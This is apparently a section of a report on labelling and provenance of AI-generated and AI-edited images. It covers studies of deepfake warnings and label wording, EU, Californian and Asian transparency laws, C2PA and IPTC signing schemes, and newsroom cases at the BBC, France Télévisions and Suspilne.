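Labeling real pictures too could stop people from taking a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. In the earlier work on headlines, a "Verified" label removed the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way, and YouTube's notice for camera footage is a step in this direction. But so few photographs have a signed record that most real pictures would still have no label.

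### Known fakes still persuade

An accurate, prominent label may not cancel the effect of a picture, even when the viewer believes the label. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a secretly filmed video in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, some saw a deepfake of it, and a control group saw a version in which noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from -3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

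The second experiment compared a general reminder that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that this video was one:

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group, which never heard the confession, gave an average guilt rating of -0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the effect. Even people who said they believed a warning rated Carter guiltier than the control group did. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

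The right-hand column shows the harm a false alarm can do. A false warning on the real confession reduced the guilt rating to 1.29, which would help a guilty official. The general reminder also made the real video less persuasive, although it did not make people more likely to call it a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings.

Each cell of the table covers only 34 to 40 people. Carter was also a character in a story, and participants may have accepted the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But the third experiment gave a similar result with a different deepfake method and a different story, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Among viewers who were warned, 56 per cent relied on the fake to conclude that she had eaten meat, compared with 87.5 per cent of viewers without a warning.

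Stronger warnings do not seem to be an easy solution. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a test with a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, in which undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in *Communication Research* that found deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

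Labels also fail to weaken written arguments, but this is less worrying. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,601 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* adds that 92 per cent of participants believed the label they saw. A good argument for a policy is still good if AI wrote it, but a photograph of a crime is evidence only because of how it was made. Viewers who learn that AI invented the scene should therefore disregard it, though many don't.

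### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

Label designers choose between process labels, which describe how the content was made ("AI-generated"), and harm labels, which describe the risk ("Misleading"). A platform can base a process label on the digital source type recorded in a manifest, but for a harm label somebody has to judge the picture against the claim made with it.

Viewers understand the terms used in labels fairly well. Ziv Epstein and colleagues found in 2023 that people associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intended to mislead. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the events shown by 0.14 standard deviations, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27.

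Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost no difference between the "AI-generated" label (0.27) and the "Misleading" label (0.28). They attribute this to people treating any label as a general signal to be careful. The wording may also be responsible, because the small print under "Misleading" also disclosed that AI had generated the media. The experiment therefore compared an AI notice with an AI notice plus a warning, so it can't show what a warning does alone.

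If viewers treat a label describing how media was made as a warning, they won't see it as neutral, even if its wording is. Meta ran into this problem in 2024, when photographers complained that its "Made with AI" label had falsely flagged their pictures. Meta replaced it with "AI info", which doesn't sound like an accusation but also gives viewers less information.

### Lightly edited photographs

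A yes-or-no label doesn't work for a lightly edited photograph because it doesn't show whether the edit matters, and viewers tend to take it to mean "false" either way. One of Pawelczyk and colleagues' fakes showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after a fight against Jake Paul. The fight took place but the flag was invented, so neither "Did this event happen?" nor "Is this AI?" has a good one-word answer.

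Höltervennhoff and colleagues also ran focus groups with 18 people, who disagreed about how to label partial edits. A few thought that minor changes such as background enhancement needed no label, since filters had never had one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle one can change the meaning. Some suggested separate labels for pictures "enhanced" and "edited" with AI, but one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

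A layered display would avoid forcing everything into one label. For the demonstration picture, the first layer could read "Photograph, edited with AI", and further taps could show the edited region, its description and the camera's thumbnail.

None of these experiments tested such a display on an AI-edited photograph. Feng and colleagues came closest, with panels for the two composites that included a gallery of the source pictures. People moved furthest towards the truth on these posts. The gallery may explain this, but the study had no version of the panel without it. C2PA's design guidelines also included a more detailed view, which the researchers did not build. Many participants clicked the inactive button for it, and some asked for a way to zoom in and compare versions.

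Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could take one news photograph, use AI to remove a speck of dust from one copy and a bystander from another, and show each copy with a plain AI label, with the edited region marked, or with the earlier version alongside. A good display would make people more cautious about the second copy without changing their trust in the first. A display could fail if, for instance, a box drawn around the harmless repair made people suspicious of it. Young and colleagues want C2PA or its members to lead research on how to display provenance, and a test like this seems a sensible place to start.

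### The price of disclosing

People have less reason to label their content if the label reduces its audience. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as evidence that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. However, Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs and found no effect on engagement from any of them. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do in a real feed.

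Even a small loss of views from labelling would give creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Suppose a label cuts a post's views by 10 per cent, from 100 to 90, and the platform finds and labels a third of undisclosed AI posts. A creator who discloses gets 90 views, while one who doesn't gets about 97 on average, because two-thirds of undisclosed posts go unlabelled. Creators would get more views by not disclosing at any detection rate below 100 per cent, unless the platform punished them with something worse than the label.

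This would also change what viewers can learn from a label. Honest creators would label their harmless edits and lose some of their audience, while people trying to deceive would leave theirs unlabeled. Viewers who treated labels as a sign of falsehood would then doubt the more honest posts. Feng and colleagues saw a similar risk that creators who add a logo or watermark to their pictures might avoid platforms where the provenance record made this look like manipulation.

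A platform could weaken the incentive by not demoting labelled posts in its recommendations and by penalising only undisclosed edits that change a picture's meaning, though it cannot stop viewers from scrolling past labelled posts.

### Who would actually read the record?

The experiments showed participants labels and records that ordinary users may never see. Some of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus group participants had never heard of AI labels, and a couple of Feng and colleagues' participants said they would have missed the provenance icon without the introduction. Social media users typically spend a few seconds on a post, too little time to open a panel and follow three manifests.

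Picture editors, fact-checkers and court experts are more likely than ordinary viewers to read the full record. They have a reason to open it, time to compare thumbnails, and often a way to ask for the original file. Their work also reaches people who never open the record. If an editor at MS NOW had found a record of the AI edit in the portrait of Alex Pretti, the whole audience would have benefited.

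Young and colleagues' advice to leave weaker signals to forensic investigators also depends on professionals reading records better than the public does. These studies did not test whether they do, because none recruited picture editors or fact-checkers as a group. Professionals might also distrust a genuine photograph because its certificate has expired.

Ordinary viewers would still need something simple. The evidence favours describing what changed in a short, specific sentence rather than using a badge or a coloured icon, though mainly because of problems with the badges. Professionals need the manifest itself. A platform that can make only one improvement would probably do more good by letting people download the manifest than by redesigning its label.

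## What does the law require, and of whom?

Lawmakers have put most duties on the companies that make AI systems ("providers" in the EU's AI Act) and the people who use them professionally ("deployers"), rather than on platforms. No EU law specifically requires a platform to let people download a manifest. California will also regulate large platforms and the makers of cameras and phones.

| Date | Where | Who has to act |
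|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new AI systems must mark their output, and deployers must label deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large AI generators must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of systems already on the market must mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must keep provenance data and let users see it |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones must offer provenance records |

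The EU dates come from Article 50 of the AI Act and a 2026 amendment that gave older systems four extra months to comply. The California legislature set the state's dates in October 2025, when it amended its AI Transparency Act.

### Companies that make AI systems

Article 50(2) applies to anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. These providers must put machine-readable marks on the images, sound, video and text their systems produce, and ensure that people can detect the output as AI-generated or manipulated. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, and providers may take costs and the state of the art into account.

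The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) set out how the Commission reads the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. On this reading, a real photograph that AI has partly altered can need a mark, as a fully generated picture does. Open-source systems and foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU must also comply.

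But the Commission does not expect providers to keep a full history of a file's origin and changes. A mark that distinguishes AI output from other content is enough. The program that edited the demonstration picture could therefore comply without recording that it had removed a man or where he had stood.

California's Act covers companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound their systems create, with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. An investigator can learn more from the hidden disclosure than from the EU's minimum, but neither has to describe the edit.

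### What the EU's code adds

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code that independent experts had drafted. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) can use it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 50. Some of its measures are mandatory for signatories and others are only recommendations:

| Measure for AI providers | Status |
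|---|---|
| Signed metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Mandatory |
| An imperceptible watermark | Mandatory |
| A free way to detect the marks | Mandatory |
| Keeping metadata marks on files that the AI system transforms | Mandatory, on a best-efforts basis |
| The name of the AI system and its provider | Encouraged |
| The type of edit, such as removing an object | Encouraged |
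| The location of the AI changes, in detection results | Optional |
| Keeping metadata marks on platforms that signatories run | Encouraged |

The code requires two layers because its drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four legal criteria. It does not name a standard for the signed metadata, but IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA fits the description. A company that follows C2PA's guidance will record more than the code requires, including the time of the AI edit and the program that made it.

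The detection rules should help outsiders most. Signatories must let independent researchers, journalists and fact-checkers use their detectors free of charge and without a limit on volume. An auditor checking 100,000 posts for a company's watermark would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. The detector must also be able to issue a signed result containing a hash of the file, so that the auditor can later prove what the detector found. Signatories must delete submitted files immediately after the check, which matters to a journalist checking a leaked picture.

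Someone with an unlabelled picture still has to guess which company's detector to try. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this through a common query method, a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector, or a detector shared by several companies. The signal would also help anyone looking up a lost manifest to choose a detector, but only for pictures from companies that adopt it.

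Signatories must also test whether their marks survive cropping, recompression, screenshots, and printing and rescanning, and must assess attacks such as copying a mark to another file. The code sets no minimum score. Until regulators endorse common benchmarks, companies test against their own, so two companies could both report compliance based on results that can't be compared.

WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft addressed privacy in its measures on watermarks and logging but not in its measure on signed metadata, the most widely applicable one. The final version encourages signatories to leave sensitive information out of the metadata, or to keep it separate if a user asks. The Commission's guidelines add that providers should not process information about the creator when they mark content.

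WITNESS also wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The final code only calls for makers of open-source systems to warn users in the documentation not to remove marks. It also exempts signatories from protecting the signing key where a program runs locally and can't keep a key secret. This exemption makes it easier for open-source editors to comply, but anyone who extracts such a key could use it to sign false records.

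### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and about half were small, recently founded companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. In September, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list. Most of the news sites that had signed the part for deployers were Lithuanian or Greek, and none of the large international news agencies had signed it.

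A missing signature on the EU's code of practice is weak evidence about what a company does. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies can comply with the law by other means, though they may have to compare their measures with the code's and answer more requests from regulators.

In the September upload test in *Drowning in AI Slop*, files from Adobe and xAI's Grok had Content Credentials that the Verify site could read, while the file from Meta's generator had only ordinary metadata. The researchers found both signed metadata and a watermark in the output of three of the ten tools, those from Google, OpenAI and Runway. They could check only for Google's and OpenAI's types of watermark, so they may have missed marks from other tools. The grace period for older systems also had more than two months left at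 the time.

Some companies have also begun marking text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models by slightly changing word choice. The code requires watermarks only for text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking shorter passages would reduce their quality.

### Where standard editing ends

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that assist with standard editing, and those that do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

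| Exempt from marking | Needs a mark |
|---|---|
| Minor cropping, colour correction and sharpening | Extreme changes of light or colour that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Blurring faces | Replacing a face or substantially altering it |
| Completing the edges of an image | Changing someone's body shape or skin colour |

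The portrait of Alex Pretti with broader shoulders would fall in the right-hand column, as a change of body shape.

The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment of the format, type of media, style and meaning. An editing program can't do this when it saves the file. Its maker could try to build software that makes this assessment, but marking every generative edit would be simpler and legally safer.

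C2PA's guidance requires a source type to be recorded for any AI edit, including dust removal, which EU law treats as harmless. A platform that turned every such record into an AI label would therefore label more than the law requires. Platforms could avoid this by using the record as a reason to examine the edit and labeling only edits that affect meaning.

### Professional users and publishers

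Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a deepfake. A newspaper is a deployer if it decides how to use an AI system, but its individual journalists are not. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the choice of tools to the agency isn't a deployer either. Deployers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee an audience in the EU, for example because they post the deepfake on the open internet.

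The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. The picture must resemble people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful. It need not show a real person, and the deployer need not intend to deceive. A realistic picture of a flood in an invented town could count, but a picture of a dragon over Paris would not. The deployer must consider everyone likely to see the picture, including children and people who know little about AI.

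People must be able to see or hear the label without any special tool or extra action, so a deployer can't rely on a provider's hidden mark or on a Content Credentials panel that people have to open. The European Commission's code offers free icons, one reading "AI generated" and another "AI modified". In user tests in several EU countries, icons with such words were clearer than those without them. The code also encourages a second layer that describes what changed, such as a face. A signed manifest could supply that description, and the task force working on the icon plans to explore adding provenance data to it.

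#### Personal use

The Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The guidelines apply this exemption even to deepfakes that individuals share on social media. Under a draft from May, a publicly posted deepfake could not count as purely personal. Under the final text, the Act lets a private citizen post a fake video of a mayor without a label, though other laws may forbid it. Someone who regularly earns money from their posts is acting professionally and must label their deepfakes.

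The exemption leaves a gap. Suppose a private person in the EU had altered the MS NOW portrait after August 2026, and a broadcaster had then taken it from the internet. The private person would be exempt. The broadcaster would not be a deployer, because it only passed on someone else's edit, although media law or professional rules might still require it to label the picture. The AI Act would bind only the maker of the editing tool, and a platform could already have deleted the mark the tool added.

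#### Text, satire and news photographs

Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-written if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The review must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article, the exemption no longer applies. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

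This exemption does not cover pictures, sound or video. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has checked it, but it must label a deepfake photograph beside the article even if the editor has checked that too.

In art, satire and fiction, the deployer still has to disclose a deepfake but can do so where it does not spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. The ordinary rules apply to news reporting and to works that both inform and entertain.

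Deciding whether an edit needs a label still takes judgement, as the demonstration picture shows. The Commission lists removing a passer-by from the background among edits that may be too minor to create a deepfake, but it also warns that substantial background edits to journalistic images can mislead people. If the man had wandered into the shot, the newspaper could probably publish the edited picture without a label. If he was a police officer standing among peaceful demonstrators, removing him would change what the picture shows about the event, and the newspaper should label it. The signed record would be the same in both cases, apart from any description the program added.

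### Platforms

A platform that only distributes other people's media is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. Meta, for example, has committed as a signatory to the code to marking what its own AI systems produce, but the code only encourages it to keep such marks when people upload the files to Instagram.

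The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. The provision covers manipulated media whatever the technique, including forgeries made by hand in Photoshop.

*Drowning in AI Slop* calls this measure a clear expectation but not a direct obligation. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it. A 2025 code of conduct on disinformation commits Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI. But neither the Act nor the public guidance specifies what a label should look like or which detection methods a platform should use. A platform that misses most deepfakes, as the four in that audit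 did, could still argue that its measures are reasonable given the state of the art.

Platforms' own rules also leave gaps. In August 2026, X did not explicitly require creators to label AI content, and Instagram required labels on AI video and sound but not on images. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce the rules they set, which gives them little reason to write strict ones.

Outsiders can't easily check how platforms label content. Platforms must submit their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but it has no filter for labelling decisions. Of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31 per cent concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those recorded a removal or demotion.

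From January 2027, California requires social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must tell users when reliable provenance data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it. They must also let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloadable copy or through a link. They may not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature where keeping them is technically feasible.

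If platforms comply, the rule would address the weakest point in the chain, since they deleted most original records in recent tests. It covers only data about the device or system and the content's authenticity, not data that could identify the user, so a platform could still remove a filmmaker's name. Much will depend on the meaning of "knowingly" and "technically feasible". A platform might argue that it cannot keep a valid signature after resizing a picture, but Cloudflare's image service already preserves the old manifest and signs a new one.

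### Cameras and phones

The AI Act places no duty on makers of devices that only record what is in front of them. A phone maker becomes a provider when it offers generative editing, so Google and Samsung have to mark a picture when their software inserts a person into it. Ordinary sharpening and noise reduction are exempt. It is less clear whether a zoom that fills in missing detail with a diffusion model is exempt, because the Commission exempts pixel filling for "enhanced clarity" but not edits that affect meaning.

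California requires makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices to offer a hidden disclosure with the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time. The rule applies to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. They must add the disclosure by default, as far as this is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards. Samsung originally signed only AI edits, which would not satisfy this rule because unedited photographs would need a record too.

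Signing by default would produce many more records of real photographs, but it would also affect people who never look at their settings, including some who film soldiers or police. The required fields do not include the photographer's name or location, so the main risk to such users comes from using the same certificate for all of a camera's pictures.

### China, India and South Korea

China's rules give platforms the most specific procedure. Since 1 September 2025, AI services there have had to add a visible label to the content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell users that the content is AI-generated if the label is present, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and suspected of being AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI generation.

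India's February 2026 rules require services that create realistic synthetic media to label it prominently and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare such media and take technical steps to check their declarations. The rules do not count routine edits made in good faith, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, as synthetic media if they do not distort the content.

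South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer AI products and services to disclose that generative AI produced an output, and to do so clearly if people could mistake the output for reality. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### Rules that ask for more than the technology can do

California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. This qualification may answer Young and colleagues' objection that the rule is infeasible, but it also leaves companies unsure how robust their marks must be. The EU's wording has a similar weakness. IPTC concludes that no current technology meets all four of the EU's criteria, so regulators can judge companies only by how hard they have tried and how they compare with others.

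Requiring platforms to display provenance data can also mislead people if the data is insecure. California's platform rule covers data that follows an established standards body's specifications, which appears to include IPTC's unsigned fields as well as C2PA manifests. Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by marking it as AI-generated in the IPTC fields, and a platform that displayed them without checking could help spread the false label. The platform could argue that unsigned data does not "reliably" indicate AI involvement and leave it out of the notice, but it might still have to let users inspect it.

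Young and colleagues' advice to show the public only high-confidence results is therefore hard to reconcile with a duty to make all available data open to inspection. A platform could probably satisfy both by showing valid manifests in the main notice and putting unsigned fields on a separate page with a warning. Under China's three categories, by contrast, platforms show the public even their suspicions.

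Under California's camera rule, a maker could include every required field without the secure hardware that trustworthy signing needs. Young and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first require methods that are ready for use, then raise their expectations as the technology improves. California follows this approach in staggering the dates its duties take effect, but not in its wording on removal.

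Existing files limit what any of these rules can achieve. The European Commission does not require anyone to mark or label pictures that AI generated or altered before 2 August 2026. Older unmarked AI images will stay in circulation legally, even if every provider complies from now on.

### Penalties and enforcement

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros would pay at most 300,000 euros.

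California's penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year would cost about 1.8 million dollars. For a company with an annual turnover of 100 billion euros, the EU's maximum fine would be 3 billion euros. A large AI company therefore has far more reason to worry about the EU's penalty than California's.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the best-known generators. Anyone can lodge a complaint. Authorities may reduce a fine for a company that follows the code, and they will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act separately and can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

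Enforcement of the marking rules has barely begun. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and those systems include many of the generators whose pictures already circulate. The first cases are likely to concern missing marks, because a regulator can test for these by generating a picture and running the detector. A missing label on an edited news photograph would be much harder to pursue, because the regulator would have to show that AI altered the picture, that a professional user was responsible, and that the edit could mislead people. A signed edit history would be good evidence that AI altered the picture and might help show who was responsible, but Article 50 does not require the newspaper to keep one.

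## Does provenance make publishers answerable for AI edits?

Accountability for an AI edit requires an identifiable party, a record of what that party did, someone entitled to ask about it, and a consequence if the answer is inadequate. News organisations already have much of this without provenance metadata. When MS NOW aired the altered portrait of Alex Pretti, it was clear which channel had shown it, and the channel had to explain itself. But it had no record of the edit, because it had taken the file from the internet. A signed edit history could fill that gap. Whether it would also make a publisher answer for an edit depends on who signs the history and what they commit to by signing.

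### Who answers for the removed bystander?

In the demonstration picture, a photographer removed a man with generative fill, and three products signed manifests along the way. Suppose the man recognises the scene and complains that the newspaper has erased him from a protest he attended. He could put a different question to each party:

| Party | What its signature covers | What he could ask |
|---|---|---|
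| Camera maker | The original capture | Did the camera record the scene correctly and protect its key? |
| Maker of the editing program | The crop and the generative fill | Did the program record the edit accurately? |
| Maker of the publishing system | The resizing and export | Did the system keep the earlier records? |
| Newspaper, if it adds its identity | The statements it chooses to endorse | Why did you publish the edited picture? |
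| Photographer, if she adds hers | The statements she chooses to endorse | Why did you remove me? |

A man edited out of a newspaper photo would most want answers from the photographer and the newspaper, but the C2PA standard doesn't require either of them to sign the photo's provenance metadata. The signatures it does require come from companies that had no say in whether to remove him.

If the editing program had recorded the fill as manual retouching, its maker, which signed the record, would be responsible for the error. But the man has no contract with that company, and C2PA set up its conformance programme to assess products, not to settle disputes about pictures.

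The newspaper would probably benefit most from the record. Its picture editor could open the editing manifest, see that somebody used generative fill at 14:32 on a strip near the right side, and ask the photographer why. Without the manifest, the editor would depend on the photographer's memory and on whether she had kept the original. But the manifest identifies a program rather than a person, so if several people share a computer, the newspaper also needs its own login records to show who was using it.

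The standard gives the man no right to see any of this. He would have to go through the newspaper's complaints procedure, a press council or a court. Provenance could give those bodies better evidence, but it doesn't give him any new power to demand an explanation.

### How a publisher proves its identity

Anyone can buy the editing program, so its signature looks the same whether a newspaper or a forger was using it. A publisher can add its own name through an identity assertion, but readers can rely on the name only if somebody has checked it. IPTC does this for news organisations through its Verified News Publishers List. As IPTC describes the process, joining and using the list works roughly as follows:

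1. The publisher applies. On IPTC's *Verified News Publisher List application form*, it certifies that news makes up at least 5 per cent of its weekly output in one medium, measured in articles of more than 200 words, images, or minutes of audio and video.
2. IPTC checks the publisher's identity and issues a credential that lasts a year. In the programme's first phase, this could be an email from IPTC's managing director.
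3. The publisher creates a pair of keys and applies to an approved certificate authority. The authority confirms that the organisation exists and that the applicant may act for it.
4. IPTC adds the publisher's certificate to the list.
5. The publisher signs its pictures and videos, and a validator that supports the list can tell readers that the signer is a verified news publisher.

The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada joined first, followed by the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle and the news agency AFP. According to IPTC, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ have since joined.

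The newspaper's certificate would let a reader tell its pictures from those of an impostor using the same software. IPTC protects this distinction by refusing to list certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several clients. Under the policy it updated in November 2026, listing such a certificate would make every client a verified news publisher. Certificates stay on the list after they expire so that people can still check older pictures, which means a publisher can't get rid of an embarrassing signature by letting its certificate lapse.

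IPTC confirms who an organisation is but does not vet what it publishes, and says it makes no judgement about its editorial position. The 5 per cent threshold measures how much news an organisation publishes, so a propaganda outlet could meet it, although IPTC still has to approve each application. IPTC's role is similar to that of a company registrar, who confirms that a firm exists without vouching for its products.

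IPTC's rules for withdrawing a publisher's status follow the same approach. IPTC's examples of grounds for withdrawal are false details in the application, someone else using the publisher's certificate or key, and a request from the publisher itself. The publisher normally has 30 days to fix a problem that can be fixed. A newspaper that let an outsider use its key could lose its status, but none of the examples covers deliberately publishing a misleading AI edit. IPTC writes that grounds "can include" these examples, so it could act on others.

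There is a good reason for this neutrality. An industry body that could remove publishers for inaccurate journalism would have some of the powers of a press licensing authority, and governments would have an incentive to influence it. But the neutrality also means that consequences for publishing a misleading picture have to come from outside that body.

### What the publisher's signature commits it to

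When the list launched, the publisher signed the whole manifest in its own name, which IPTC (2024) called a key requirement for many media outlets. Under C2PA's conformance programme, approved tools now sign the manifest, and the publisher signs a separate identity assertion inside it. The newer arrangement is more precise, because readers can distinguish what the software recorded from what the publisher endorsed. It also lets a newspaper attach its name to the export of a picture without endorsing the record of how the photographer edited it.

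IPTC's advice to publishers would close this loophole, but it involves deleting the earlier manifests. Under this practice, called clean slate stamping, the newspaper replaces them with a new manifest that it signs just before publication. According to IPTC, the newspaper's identity assertion then means that it stands by both the content and the processes that led to publication. A newspaper that made this broad commitment could hardly blame the photographer or the editing program for an edit it hadn't noticed.

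Without the earlier manifests, however, the man who complained would know whom to ask but would have only the newspaper's word for what happened. Broadcasters disagree about whether it is better to carry provenance from the camera or add it at publication. Participants discussed the two approaches at a workshop described in IPTC's *News organisations gather in Paris to collaborate on securing media provenance*.

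Newspapers could publish the clean manifest and keep the full chain in an archive. If the public manifest included a hash of the archived file, an investigator could check that the newspaper had not replaced the file after a complaint. The newspaper would not have to publish any of the file's contents.

### The BBC and the Haiti video

In March 2024, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, became one of the first newsroom teams to publish Content Credentials. According to BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, the feature showed where an image or video came from and how journalists had checked it, and embedded this information in the file so it would remain available outside the BBC.

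One of the videos featured at the launch showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti, with audible gunfire. On 28 March, the BBC published a correction after someone pointed out that a social media user had misleadingly added some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted the passage and changed its commentary.

The credential did not prevent this error, and in its correction the BBC did not credit it with exposing the error. The social media user had edited the sound before the video reached the newsroom, without a tool that would have recorded the edit for the BBC. The edit would also have gone unrecorded if AI had generated the false sound. A manifest that starts in the newsroom can record what journalists checked, but not earlier edits that they missed.

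The credential may still have helped indirectly. A broadcaster that explains how it verified a video gives outside experts something specific to test, and it can't as easily claim later that it never vouched for the footage. In its correction, the BBC also identified the fault and said what it had done about it, which many corrections don't do.

The case shows a gap in how C2PA handles mistakes. A certificate authority can revoke a publisher's certificate, but that affects every file the publisher signed with it. If a broadcaster had signed 1,000 videos with one certificate and got one wrong, revocation would also discredit the other 999. The broadcaster could publish a corrected video with a new manifest, but copies of the original video would still validate. To fix this, validators could check the publisher's manifest repository for a correction to that particular file. Publishers would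 have to keep the repository running, and validators would need a way to check it without revealing who was viewing which file.

### France Télévisions

France Télévisions signs its midday and evening news bulletins every day. *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (Rat, 2025) describes how the broadcaster's engineers spent six months automating the process with Dalet, which makes its news production system. The system signs each bulletin immediately after editors approve it. The manifest includes the journalists' names and the sources of the footage, and an identity certificate identifies France Télévisions as the source of the bulletin.

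This is close to ideal for accountability inside a newsroom. Signing follows editorial approval, so the signature marks when the organisation accepted responsibility for the bulletin. The names also give an editor a place to start if a viewer disputes a scene.

The arrangement is less useful outside the newsroom. The broadcaster signs each bulletin as a single video file, according to IPTC. A 20-second clip cut from the bulletin and posted elsewhere will normally lack the signature. A signature on the whole bulletin also doesn't show whether AI altered a particular shot, unless the newsroom's own records include that information.

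Signing video was easier than getting the signed video to viewers. Rat found that some of the broadcaster's suppliers were not ready, though many advertised their involvement in C2PA. The engineers had to start with progressive download, in which the player fetches an ordinary video file, and were still working on streaming.

Neither Rat nor Jouinot (2025), in *France Télévisions adopts the C2PA standard to authenticate its content*, reports an error that the credentials exposed or prevented. Both wrote around the time of the launch, so their reports are weak evidence about what has happened since. Prevention would also be hard to observe, because someone who decides not to forge a bulletin leaves no trace.

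### Suspilne

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has a stronger reason than most to prove that its pictures are real, because it reports on a war in which footage and claims about footage are used as weapons. In July 2026, it introduced a beta version of Content Credentials on its website, starting with photographs. Readers can click a "cr" mark to see where a picture came from and how it was edited. Suspilne plans to add sound and video later.

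Suspilne's system can record more of a picture's history than the BBC's could for the Haiti video, because it includes cameras that sign pictures at capture. But the project's grant paid for only two of these cameras. For photographs from other cameras or from witnesses, editors still have to establish the history in the usual way.

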